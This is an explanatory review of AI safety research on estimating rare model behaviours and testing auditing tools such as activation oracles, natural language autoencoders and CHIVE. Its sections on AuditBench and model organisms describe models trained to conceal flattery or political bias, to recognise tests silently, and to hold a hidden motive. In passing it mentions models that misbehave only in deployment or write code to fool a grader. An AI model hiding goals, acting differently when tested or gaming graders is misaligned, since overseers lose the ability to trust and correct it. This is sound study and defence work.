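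*A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), an unofficial digest by a participant, reports that many strong entries ran the network on carefully spaced inputs instead of random ones and skipped neurons that were almost never active. One team improved cumulant propagation and got an error 77% lower than the third-order version's, but this was still about eight times the error of well-spaced sampling on the same networks.

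For the second phase, the organisers switched to 16 layers of 1,024 neurons to give cumulant propagation a better chance. A cumulant-based entry was around tenth on the public leaderboard when its developer published the method (504aldo, in *Everything we tried*). The winners were due to be announced on 15 November 2026, but no final results for either phase appear to be public as of early December. In the first phase, contestants found no way to use the weights of deep random networks to beat good sampling, but the contest was too short to show that no such method exists.

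### AlgZoo and the difficulty of trained networks

Trained networks are harder because training makes the weights depend on one another in ways that random weights don't. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* is a collection of tiny trained networks, with 8 to 1,408 weights, meant as test cases for understanding a network fully. The Center has spent the most time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. The aim is to calculate a network's accuracy from its weights.

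| Weights | Length of list | Accuracy | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | Fully understood |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less understood; estimate roughly matches sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Partly understood; no estimate that matches sampling |

For the smallest of the three networks, the researchers worked out each linear piece of the network's function and calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000. This took a handful of operations, while sampling would have needed tens of thousands of lists. But the number of pieces grows exponentially with depth, so the approach can't be used on much deeper networks.

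The researchers found that five of the 16 neurons in the network with 432 weights track the largest number so far, though some of the five leave one number out. Most of the other 11 have denser connections, and nobody has explained them. The researchers used the same idea to build a 99% accurate network by hand, but it has 22 neurons and doesn't explain how the trained one works.

Sampling is hard to match on such networks. Running the 432-weight network on 10,000 random lists gives its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. The Alignment Research Center would consider it a major breakthrough to match sampling from the weights for most of the larger networks in the collection. A current language model has at least a million times as many weights.

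The researchers also use a stricter test of understanding, which measures how much of the network's success is still surprising. They add the surprise in the facts they had to check for an explanation to the surprise left in the result. For the network with ten weights, they checked 14 bits of information on the signs and sizes of weights, 4 bits on which coefficients were larger, and about 22 bits on two near-equalities, for a total of about 40 bits. They consider the network fully understood because selecting its weights in training plausibly took about as many bits.

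### The conjecture that weights can always match sampling

Wu and colleagues call a method *mechanistic* if it derives estimates from the workings of a network instead of from samples. They conjecture that a mechanistic estimator can match any other estimator, including sampling, if it is also given information about how training produced the weights. Their reasoning is that choosing deliberately what to check should never be worse than checking at random. They admit that the conjecture is bold, as it would mean, for example, that one could estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them play.

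Nobody can prove or refute this *matching sampling principle* in its current form, because "mechanistic" has no formal definition. ARC hoped to avoid this problem with a stronger conjecture that can be stated formally. With *N* samples, the squared error of sampling is proportional to 1/*N*. The sum of these errors over all values of *N* is infinite, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. The stronger conjecture was that some mechanistic estimator always has a finite sum of squared errors, so it beats sampling by at least a small margin.

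The conjecture is very likely false. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) report in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to a formal version of it, which they then verified by computer. Some estimators beat sampling in the conjectured way on particular problems, such as calculating the share of inputs that satisfy a random logical formula. The counterexample does not refute the matching sampling principle, and Hilton and colleagues consider it only slight evidence against the principle. The evidence for the principle is also limited, because it comes mainly from wide random networks, special mathematical problems and a few very small trained networks.

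### Forecasts from the riskiest queries

Another approach needs no access to the weights, only the probabilities of the model's answers. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from the riskiest queries in a small test to the riskiest query in a large deployment. They give every query an *elicitation probability*, the probability that the model's answer to it shows the behaviour. A query can have an elicitation probability of 1% even if the model refuses it every time in a short test. The forecast has four steps:

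1. Measure the elicitation probability *p* of each test query.
2. Convert it to a score ψ = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises with *p*.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln *S* = *a*ψ + *b*, where *S* is the share of queries that score above ψ.
4. For a deployment of *n* queries, set *S* to 1/*n*, solve for ψ and convert it back to a probability.

Extreme value theory, the mathematics of maxima, justifies the straight line. It shows that the highest values from many distributions follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores follow the Gumbel pattern, one of the three, which makes the line approximately straight far enough into the tail.

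Suppose a company tests 1,000 queries and finds that one in 100 scores above −2.0 and one in 1,000 scores above −1.5. The line through these two points rises by 0.5 for every tenfold increase in queries.

| Share of queries | Score | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −2.0 | 0.06% (measured) |
| 1 in 1,000 | −1.5 | 1.1% (measured) |
| 1 in 10,000 | −1.0 | 6.6% (forecast) |
| 1 in 100,000 | −0.5 | 19% (forecast) |

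Small errors in the line matter. If the score rose by 0.4 instead of 0.5 per step, the last forecast would be 13% instead of 19%.

Jones and colleagues generated up to 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, and compared the forecast with the measured value. The tests covered Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders for a baseline that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the measured value 72% of the time. If the 72% figure and the 1.7 average cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

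The new method underestimated 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. This makes the new method safer, though an unbiased method would underestimate about half the time. It also did better with more test queries. Of the forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten.

The method assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as those in deployment, which fails if attackers adapt to the model. Most of the experiments used one specific harmful text as the behaviour, because its probability can be computed in one run. The probability of any harmful answer could be higher. The test queries must also reach far enough into the tail. Suppose one query in 50,000 contains a phrase that always triggers the behaviour. A test of 1,000 queries has a 98% chance of containing none of these, in which case the fitted line would not account for them. A deployment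 of 100,000 queries has an 86% chance of containing at least one.

### Possible checks on a frontier model

Each method allows some checks on a frontier model, but none covers the rarest events.

| Method | Possible check | What remains unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Counting random samples | More samples from recent use | Inputs that differ from recent use |
| Importance sampling | Running the triggers it finds | Triggers the search missed |
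| Activation extrapolation and splitting | Events common enough to count | Rarer events |
| Calculation from weights | None yet, since no method works on large trained transformers | The whole estimate |
| Tail forecasts | A larger held-out set of queries, then records after release | Kinds of query missing from both |

*Importance sampling* gives the most concrete evidence. Suppose a search finds a phrase that appears in one conversation in ten million, and the company's model leaks a password in 90 of 100 random conversations that contain it. This phrase alone accounts for about 90 leaks in a billion conversations. The true number could be much higher because there may be other triggers, so a search that finds nothing doesn't show that the model is safe. Wu and Hilton's version also needs the probability of each prompt, which is unknown for real conversations. They suggest using a second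 model that generates prompts with known probabilities, but those prompts would have to resemble real ones.

*Activation extrapolation and splitting* can be tested on less rare events. The company could choose 50 harmless outputs with probabilities between one in 1,000 and one in 100,000, estimate each probability from 1,000 runs, and then count how often each output occurs in ten million runs. Even the rarest would appear about 100 times, enough for a standard error of 10%. This is the same kind of held-out test as the one for trends over model size. But success would be limited evidence about outputs that occur once in a billion conversations, because those may come from a separate mechanism, while outputs that occur once in 100,000 may arise from ordinary variation between prompts.

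*Tail forecasts* are easier to test, since a developer can make a forecast from 1,000 queries and check it against 100,000. After release, the developer can compare the forecast for the first billion queries with what its monitoring finds, but this works only if the monitoring detects the behaviour, and any harm will already have happened by then.

The hardest case is a model that looks for signs of being tested and misbehaves only in deployment. Wu and Hilton suggest estimating the probability of catastrophic behaviour over a distribution broad enough to include every possible deployment input, if only with tiny probability. This avoids having to guess which inputs the model would treat as real use. But the probability to be estimated could then be far below one in a billion. At that level, there are no events to count on a frontier model, and no known answers even for the small transformers.

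## Testing tools on large models with planted answers

Researchers can't count a behaviour that never occurs in testing, but they can plant a concealed behaviour in a model and check whether a tool finds it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in copies of the 70-billion-parameter model Llama 3.3. These included flattering users and quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

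They planted each behaviour in two ways. In *transcript training*, the model learned from 3,000 conversations that showed the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. In *document training*, it learned from 40,000 invented reports of tests in which a model had shown the behaviour. The resulting models often disclosed the behaviour when asked directly, so the researchers also trained them not to. One method used only examples of evasive answers, and the other (KTO) also penalised disclosures. With fourteen behaviours, two planting methods and two kinds of secrecy training, they produced 56 models.

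A planted answer provides less information than an exact value on a toy model. Researchers know what the model does, but not which components do it or how many are involved, so they can test whether a tool detects the behaviour but not how accurately it measures a quantity. If a tool reports a behaviour other than the planted one, the report may be a false alarm or a real behaviour that the model already had. The advantage is that the network is full-sized and contains everything else that a language model learns, unlike the constructed toy networks discussed earlier.

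### Activation oracles

An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions in ordinary language about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start from a copy of the model under study, the target, and use it as follows:

1. Run the target on a prompt and save its activations from one layer.
2. Write a prompt for the oracle with one placeholder token per saved activation, followed by a question such as "What is the secret word?"
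3. At each placeholder, add the saved activation *v* to the oracle's own activation *h*, which gives *h* + ‖*h*‖ *v*/‖*v*‖.
4. Let the oracle write its answer.

The formula rescales *v* to the length of *h*, so only its direction reaches the oracle.

The training set has about a million examples of three kinds. In the first, the oracle answers questions about the target's hidden instructions, such as an instruction to talk like a pirate. In the second, it answers yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a review is positive. In the third, it predicts the words just before or after the place where the activations came from. All these activations come from the original target, but the trained oracle can also read activations from fine-tuned versions of it.

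One test uses 20 copies of the model Gemma-2-9B, each trained to give hints about a secret word without ever writing it. The oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On a task with secret instructions, the oracle scored 59% against 52%, but a simple prompting trick did better than both.

### Answers recovered from the text

The oracle is trained mostly to predict nearby words, so it is good at reconstructing the text behind an activation. *Text inversion* means answering from this reconstructed text instead of from anything deeper in the model's state. Suppose a model writes about modular arithmetic and then starts to reconsider. If the oracle answers that the model is unsure about modular arithmetic, it may only have recovered the words, which anyone could have read.

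Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, tested for text inversion by keeping the words fixed. They took 54 neutral fragments, such as "That means we only need to", from a model's solutions to complete problems and inserted them into its solutions to versions of those problems that lacked a necessary fact. The oracle gave the same answer about missing information in 53 of the 54 pairs and never named the missing fact. This suggests text inversion, but the same result would occur if the activations at those fragments did not encode that a fact was missing.

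An oracle can also answer from information in its own weights. When Jakkli and colleagues asked about politically censored facts, the oracle did as well or better without any activations, since it is a copy of a model that had already learned those facts. A subtler problem is that the oracle may infer something the target has not. Anthropic's *Activation Oracles*, a summary for general readers, gives the example of a target that has picked up several details about a user but has not combined them to infer that the user is Irish, an inference the oracle might make itself.

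The secret-word task rules out the first two explanations. The word does not appear in the text, so reconstructing the text produces a wrong answer. Without activations, the oracle's input is identical for all 20 words, so it can be right at most one time in 20.

### Confidence on secret words

Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, used this task to test whether an oracle's confidence matches its accuracy. They studied four oracles with 8 to 27 billion parameters. Combining 20 secret words, 100 prompts for the target and three questions for the oracle gave 6,000 samples per oracle. They compared five measures of confidence:

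- *Log probability:* the probability that the oracle assigns to its answer.
- *Agreement:* the share of 20 randomly sampled answers that give the most common word.
- *Stated number:* the oracle's written reply when asked for its confidence from 0 to 100.
- *Scored labels:* the probability of the reply "very high" when the oracle must choose among five labels.
- *Forced choice:* the probability of the likeliest of the 20 candidate words, rescaled so that all 20 add up to 1.

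The *expected calibration error* is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. AUROC here measures how well the confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The table gives the range over the four oracles, and agreement was measured at the default sampling temperature.

| Measure | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
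| Log probability | 22–43% | 0.04–0.26 | 0.67–0.91 |
| Agreement | 22–43% | 0.06–0.18 | 0.72–0.89 |
| Stated number | 22–43% | 0.56–0.78 | 0.40–0.53 |
| Scored labels | 22–43% | 0.07–0.43 | 0.64–0.81 |
| Forced choice | 53–65% | 0.08–0.13 | 0.92–0.96 |

The confidence stated by the Gemma-2-9B oracle is useless. It was "100" almost every time, but only 21.7% of the answers were right, which gives a calibration error of 1 − 0.217 = 0.783. A low calibration error wouldn't be enough to make the stated confidence useful, because an oracle that always reported 22% would be well calibrated, but its confidence couldn't be used to tell right answers from wrong ones.

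Forced choice did best because most wrong answers in free text were not candidate words. For example, the oracle wrote "secret" or "password" even when the right word was the most likely of the 20 candidates. With forced choice, the most confident half of the answers was correct at least 90% of the time on every oracle.

An auditor looking for an unknown behaviour has no such list of candidates. If the true answer is missing from the list, the 20 probabilities still add up to 1, so the oracle could give a wrong answer a high probability. The accuracies are also somewhat inflated, because for three of the oracles the researchers chose the layer that gave the best results on this task. Accuracy varied about tenfold between secret words, so the effective sample size for predicting success on a new word is closer to 20 than to 6,000. The ranking of the five measures is more reliable, since it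 almost always stayed the same when the researchers resampled the words.

### AObench

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) collects 11 tests into a benchmark called AObench. Some use planted answers, including the secret words. Others cover ordinary behaviour, such as which answer the model would give if interrupted, or whether the model is about to reconsider. One test checks for text inversion by supplying the same words from different contexts and seeing whether the oracle's answer changes.

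Bauer and colleagues also trained a better oracle. They split a model's written reasoning into two parts and had another language model write questions about the second part that are hard to answer from the text of the first. They then trained the oracle to answer these questions from the model's activations on the first part. This raised the AObench score, on which chance is 0, from 0.244 to 0.310. Further changes, mainly reading five layers at once, raised it to 0.435. The new oracle's answers are more specific and contain fewer invented details, but Bauer and colleagues consider the gain in capability marginal. They expect natural language autoencoders, a related method, to be a better starting point eventually.

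The choice of score matters here too. On a test for sycophancy, the original oracle was right 50% of the time, no better than chance, because it nearly always answered "No". Its AUROC was 0.83, so its probability of "Yes" was still informative. But a bad cutoff does not explain every weak result, since Jakkli and colleagues had measured an AUROC of only about 0.60 on a similar task with a larger model.

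Keeping only answers that recur can make an oracle more reliable. On the secret words, 46.6% of single answers were correct. When Bauer and colleagues kept only answers given in at least eight of ten samples, 94.3% were correct, but only 19.4% of the cases remained.

In an early experiment, they also trained a model that took the preceding text as input instead of the activations, and it did about as well as the oracle. They do not consider this strong evidence. If the result holds up, an oracle would add little for someone who can read the same text, although it could still show what a particular activation contains.

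### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Planting a behaviour usually means *narrow fine-tuning*, which is training on many texts about a single subject. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) showed that this can make the answer too easy to find. Minder, Dumas and colleagues studied 33 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and planted content such as false facts, secret words and bad medical advice. They ran 10,000 random web texts through each model's original and fine-tuned versions and averaged the difference in activations over the first five tokens.

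These texts were unrelated to the planted subject, yet the difference revealed it. Adding the difference to a model's activations made the model write text that resembled its fine-tuning data. An auditing agent that received these results and could send five prompts to the models identified the general subject for 91% of them. An agent with 50 prompts and no access to activations identified it for 39%.

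The likely cause is overfitting. If every training text is about baking, a model can lower its loss by representing baking all the time. Removing the average difference made the fine-tuned models worse on their fine-tuning data, as expected if they had overfit. It also made two of the three tested models better on ordinary text. Broad training for chat left little or no trace of this kind.

Mixing in as much unrelated text as planted text mostly removed the traces but sometimes also weakened the planted facts. To reduce such traces, the secret-word models that Karvonen and colleagues used were trained on data that was 90% ordinary conversation. Oracles may still have an advantage on planted models, because Jakkli and colleagues found that oracles are very good at detecting a small constant shift in activations.

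### The Model Organism Lottery

The planting method also affected the results in *AuditBench*. An auditing agent investigated each model and could submit ten guesses. Averaged over the available tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on document-trained models with the simpler secrecy training, but in only 22.2% on transcript-trained models with KTO. On the latter, the agent did worse with nine of the 12 added tools than by chatting alone. But Sheshadri and colleagues did not match how strongly the models showed their behaviours, so some models may have been easier to audit just because they misbehaved more.

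Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They trained 61 models from two small language models of about a billion parameters each. The planted behaviours were false beliefs about baking, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They used seven planting methods. Six used transcripts, documents or preference pairs (a better and a worse answer to the same prompt), each with and without unrelated text. The seventh, *integrated* training, repeated the model's original preference training with part of the data altered.

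The researchers adjusted the training until models with the same planted behaviour showed it about equally often. Most rates were within six percentage points of the integrated version's. They also used *distillation*, training a new model (the student) on ordinary answers written by a planted one (the teacher). This produced another 96 models. Each student was built on a different base model from its teacher and matched to it in how often it showed the behaviour. The table shows how often an investigator using an activation oracle identified the behaviour.

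| Model | Average success |
|---|---|
| All 61-model-suite methods combined | 41.1% |
| Integrated training only | 10.8% |
| Students of transcript-trained models | 28.9% |
| Students of document-trained models | 21.7% |
| Students of preference-trained models | 5.6% |

The average over all students was 16.3%, about two-fifths of the figure for directly trained models. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that directly trained models are easier because their training texts have an unnatural style, which students don't pick up from a teacher's ordinary answers.

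No other method was consistently easy or hard, and the methods' ranking changed with the behaviour, the base model and the interpretability tool. How the researchers generated the training data also mattered, but shuffling it made little difference. Mixing in unrelated text substantially lowered the oracle's success in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and barely changed it in four. This differs from what Minder and colleagues found, perhaps partly because the planted beliefs were sometimes also weaker in their models trained on mixed data.

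All these models are small and their planted behaviours are harmless, so the percentages may not apply to a frontier model. But the study shows that the same tool can score 41% or 6% on models that behave alike, depending on how they were made.

### A test protocol

Suppose the company with the password monitor wants to test a tool that detects whether a model repeats passwords. The evidence so far suggests five requirements:

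1. *Several planting methods.* Plant the habit with transcripts, documents and preference pairs, through integrated training where the original data are available, and by distillation. Repeat this on a second base model.
2. *Matched strength.* Measure how often each model repeats a password when it has the opportunity, and adjust the training until the rates agree. Check that the habit doesn't show up in unrelated conversations. Szablewski and colleagues excluded some submarine models because ordinary output gave the answer away.
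3. *Clean controls.* Train other models in the same ways on the same amount of data, but without the habit, and count how often the tool reports it anyway.
4. *Hidden answers.* Let an investigator who does not know what was planted write down a conclusion, and have a separate judge compare it with the truth. Give a second investigator the same number of prompts and guesses but no access to the tool.
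5. *Results by method.* Report a separate success rate for each planting method.

The controls matter especially when investigators may guess several times. Ten guesses about a clean model will sometimes include "repeats private information" by luck, and the tool must beat that rate. A single average across model types would also be misleading, because it depends on the mix of models tested. A tool that succeeds on 80% of document-trained models and 10% of students scores 62.5% on a test with three document-trained models for every student, but 27.5% with the proportions reversed. Repeated runs on one model can't replace tests on additional models, because every run shares whatever made that model easy or hard.

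### Behaviour that nobody planted

Even a tool that passes this protocol may miss behaviour that arose in ordinary training. One reason is that researchers normally train the oracle on the clean version of the model from before the planting. A frontier model may have had an unwanted behaviour since its earliest training, which would leave no clean version to use.

In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) tested what happens without a clean ancestor by training oracles on models that already hid a secret word. For the models that gave hints and had the purest secret-word training, an oracle trained on the clean model recovered the word in 94% of cases, compared with 71% for oracles trained on models with other secret words and 35% for oracles trained on a model with the same word. A simple classifier could still find the word inside the failing oracles, so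 the information had reached them.

Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues found the same blind spot for Italian food and submarines. In their explanation, the oracle learns to ignore a signal present in every training example because that signal never helps it choose the right answer. They tested the worst case, in which the oracle's starting model already fully shows the behaviour.

Results on unplanted behaviour are also weaker. Jakkli and colleagues took 2,300 points where a reasoning model was about to change course and asked an oracle why. About 10% of the oracle's answers were correct and specific, and about 5% remained after they removed answers that a language model could work out from the preceding text.

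Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained a 27-billion-parameter model to print the symbol § in its answer when it recognises a prompt as a test, but not to mention this in its reasoning. They planted the symbol, but the model recognises tests from cues that the original model already used. Linear probes, activation oracles and a method that translates activations into likely words all failed to reliably predict whether the model would print the symbol.

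The label is imperfect, however. When the system prompt identified the model as one that uses the symbol, § appeared in 99.7% of answers to a multiple-choice exam but in only 5% of answers to harmful requests. In 14% of cases, the original model had mentioned that these harmful requests might be a test. The symbol also appeared in 15% of ordinary conversations. It may therefore partly mark exam-like questions, and some of the tools' apparent errors may be errors in the label.

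*Narrow finetuning is different* (Cloud and Slocum, 2025) raises similar concerns about planted models but also defends their use. The later training of frontier models is itself much narrower than their initial training on web text, so it may differ from the finetuning of planted models only in degree. A scheming model's aims might also affect its activations all the time, which would make a conspicuous planted aim realistic. Researchers who understand why an effect occurs can sometimes predict whether it will occur under other kinds of training.

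The finding that chat training leaves little or no trace weakens the first argument, and nobody can yet check the second. Sheshadri and colleagues give a more practical reply, recommending that tools be tested on many kinds of planted models because nobody knows which kinds most resemble future frontier models. This makes it less likely that a tool succeeds only because of one planting method, but all the models in such a test may still share a clean ancestor.

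Fornasiere and colleagues propose studying whether an oracle trained on an early checkpoint can audit a later one, which would help if the behaviour developed gradually in between. This may not work for the password habit, because language models learn to copy preceding text early in training, and a checkpoint from before that point might be too weak to make a useful oracle.

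## Checking the predictions that an estimate implies

When a behaviour arose in ordinary training, researchers can test a claim about its cause by measuring what the claim predicts, even though there is no planted answer to compare it with. Suppose a tool gives the company with the password monitor a list of 60 heads and marks 19 of them as the shortest route. The list implies that disabling all 60 heads will stop the model from repeating passwords, and that disabling only the 41 heads outside the shortest route will not. The list is wrong if either prediction fails. Even if both hold, it may include heads that do nothing, because disabling those as well would change neither result.

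We can test explanations in words the same way. "The model refused because the request mentioned a weapon" implies that the model will answer if someone removes the mention. Under the standard called *counterfactual simulatability*, a good explanation helps an observer predict what the model does when the input changes. Correct predictions are evidence for the explanation only if the observer could not have predicted as accurately without it.

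### Natural language autoencoders

Fluent explanations are now easy to produce. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a tool that turns an activation into a few short paragraphs of text. Unlike an activation oracle, it receives no question. It consists of two modules that start as copies of the model under study:

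- The *verbaliser* receives an activation *h* in place of one token of its prompt and writes a description.
- The *reconstructor* reads only the description and outputs an activation *ĥ*.

Training reduces the average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖². The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, which makes a description more likely if it led to a small error. The score is the share of variation explained,

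1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²),

where *h̄* is the average activation. After a preliminary stage in which both modules practise on text summaries, the score is usually 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

A description can score well and still be false, because training never checks it against the facts. Suppose the verbaliser writes "King Sejong" for every text about Korean court history. If the reconstructor learns to turn that name into the typical activation for such texts, the reconstruction error will be small even when the text never mentions him. Training could also produce a code that the reconstructor can decode but people can't read. In early experiments without the preliminary stage, the output of some runs degenerated into garbled text while reconstruction improved.

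Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little evidence of such a code in the finished tools. Paraphrasing a description, shuffling its points or translating it into French lowered the score only slightly. The verbaliser's false claims about the input text were a bigger problem. It made them at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly constant during training even as reconstruction improved. Deleting a true claim from a description usually harmed reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual false claims. Claims were more reliable when they described the text's general theme rather than specific details, and when they recurred at several neighbouring tokens. These findings on accuracy cover only claims about the input, which anyone can check against the text. Claims about the model's reasoning may be more or less accurate.

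### Tests that change the activations or the prompt

Researchers can also use the reconstructor to test a description by editing it. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model normally rhymes "grab it" with "rabbit", and the description of its activation at the end of the first line already mentions rabbits. The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese" in the description, passed both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activation. The model then used the new rhyme about half the time. This is only modest evidence that the model plans its rhymes, since adding a direction built from text about mice might simply make the word "mouse" more likely.

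A second experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt contained a formula that rewards even numbers, but the user asked for an odd one, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and added the resulting difference, odd answers became more common than after adding a random direction. The edit contained no number for the model to copy, so the description probably matched something that affected the choice. But the original tendency to give even numbers depends on small details of the prompt, and the experiment did not appear to replicate through Anthropic's public service.

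The tool's main use so far is to detect *evaluation awareness*, which means that a model recognises a test as a test. A model may do this without mentioning it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the transcript as aware if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. They then made three changes that should raise or lower this measure:

| Change | Expected effect | Result |
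|---|---|---|
| Tests instead of real use | Higher | Above 5% on 10 of 16 tests; 4% on internal coding sessions |
| Adding or subtracting a direction for "being tested" | Higher or lower | As expected on all six tests |
| Rewriting test prompts to look realistic | Lower | Lower or equal on all 11 tests, with several differences within noise |

The measure was above 5% on ten tests, and on seven of them the model never mentioned a test in its responses. The results support using the measure to compare conditions, but not relying on its absolute level, which depends on the number of tokens. If each description had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the measure would flag 5% of transcripts with 50 tokens and 39% of those with 500. The measure can also miss awareness. On a test that gives the model an opportunity for blackmail, it was lower than the share of responses in which the model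 openly mentioned a test.

None of the three changes rules out text inversion. Two alter the text, so the verbaliser could be recovering test-like wording from the activations. The third adds a direction for "being tested" and checks whether the verbaliser reports it.

The tool has also helped auditors find a motive planted in a model. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive behind dozens of odd habits. Auditors without access to the training data found the motive in 12 to 15% of attempts with the tool and in less than 3% without it.

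### CHIVE

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested whether tools of this kind help to explain behaviour that nobody planted. Their method, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), finds such behaviour and measures what changes it:

1. *Sample.* Run the target model on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and collect 30 responses to each.
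2. *Screen.* Have a second model read the responses, flag unexpected behaviour and write a yes-or-no question that detects it.
3. *Investigate.* Have an agent run 5 to 15 experiments on each behaviour. In each experiment, it edits the prompt, collects 30 new responses and measures how much the frequency of the behaviour changes.
4. *Verify.* Have a judge score how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and discard the weak cases.

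In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B had to explain a function called randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random fraction by "max", rounds down and adds "min". With the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b" and left the rest of the code unchanged, the mistake appeared in only one of 30 responses, so the original names had apparently caused it.

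Karvonen and colleagues judge claims only by the measured outcomes, because many of the agent's explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong. From each investigation they take up to four claims that a particular edit changes the frequency of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They count a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points, count it as false if the change was at most 15, and discard it if the change was in between. With 30 responses per condition, the difference between two rates near 50% has a standard error of about 13 points, so noise alone would rarely produce a change of 50. The false claims are plausible, because each was a hypothesis that the agent considered worth testing.

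After the researchers removed vague, irreproducible and confounded cases, 1,294 claims about Gemma remained, 682 true and 612 false. A predictor, Claude Opus 4.8 in the main experiment, read the transcript and a claim and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In other runs it could also consult an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder up to five times. The predictor could not edit prompts or activations, because that would amount to running the experiment. The table gives the AUROC for telling true claims from false ones.

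| Information available | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor, and two of them made Gemini's predictions much worse. The conclusion held for a second target model, Qwen3-8B, and under different limits on tool calls and tokens. Karvonen and colleagues also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimising the prompts and settings for each tool, but this produced no gain either.

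### Why the tools did not help

The tools changed 8 to 16% of the predictor's yes-or-no answers, mostly towards "this edit has no effect". With the natural language autoencoder, accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on false claims but fell from 73% to 63% on true ones.

The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. In a subset of 479 true claims, the autoencoder's descriptions included the causal link for only three. Weaker hints appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but adding them to the predictions from the transcript raised the AUROC by only 0.001.

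The autoencoder's descriptions could also mislead the predictor. When a user asked about streamers' goals on the video site Twitch, Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. The name was a default value in the instructions for a different tool, and changing that default stopped the behaviour. The descriptions referred to famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly predicted that changing the default would have no effect. Its prediction from the transcript alone had leaned slightly towards the right answer.

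This also helps explain why the same tools do better on planted behaviour. A secret word or motive planted by fine-tuning stands out in the activations because it appears nowhere in the conversation. In CHIVE, the cause is part of the prompt, so the predictor can already read it.

People who use these tools may object that the tools are meant to suggest hypotheses, not to decide between them. Karvonen and colleagues therefore tested whether Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5 could guess the causes of four behaviours that the natural language autoencoder had helped to explain, given only descriptions of the behaviours. For every behaviour, the reported cause was among the model's first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. The sample is small, and the people who wrote the descriptions knew the causes, so their wording may have given hints. Still, a claim that a tool discovered something should come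 with a comparison of this kind.

A model's own account of its behaviour did not provide extra information either. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to judge claims about itself, then tested it on a new task in which users add their own opinion to a moral question. Before training, it always answered that removing the opinion would change its response. Afterwards, it detected 82% of the cases where this was true, with 9% false alarms. But Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the same kind of data about Qwen, predicted Qwen's behaviour equally well. The training apparently taught both models how Qwen tends to behave, and there was no sign that Qwen could draw on its own internal state.

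### How far the result applies to safety investigations

In a blog post with the same title, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) discuss what this means for *system cards*, the documents in which developers report their tests of a new model. They give several reasons why the result may not carry over:

- Most CHIVE behaviours are simple, such as a coding mistake or an odd choice in a story. Sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, may have a clearer representation in the activations.
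- System cards often make claims about what a model represented, for example that it "knew" its code was hiding something. Such a state can be worth detecting even if it did not cause the action.
- Investigators can concentrate on cases where a tool's output is unusually specific, while CHIVE measures the average case.
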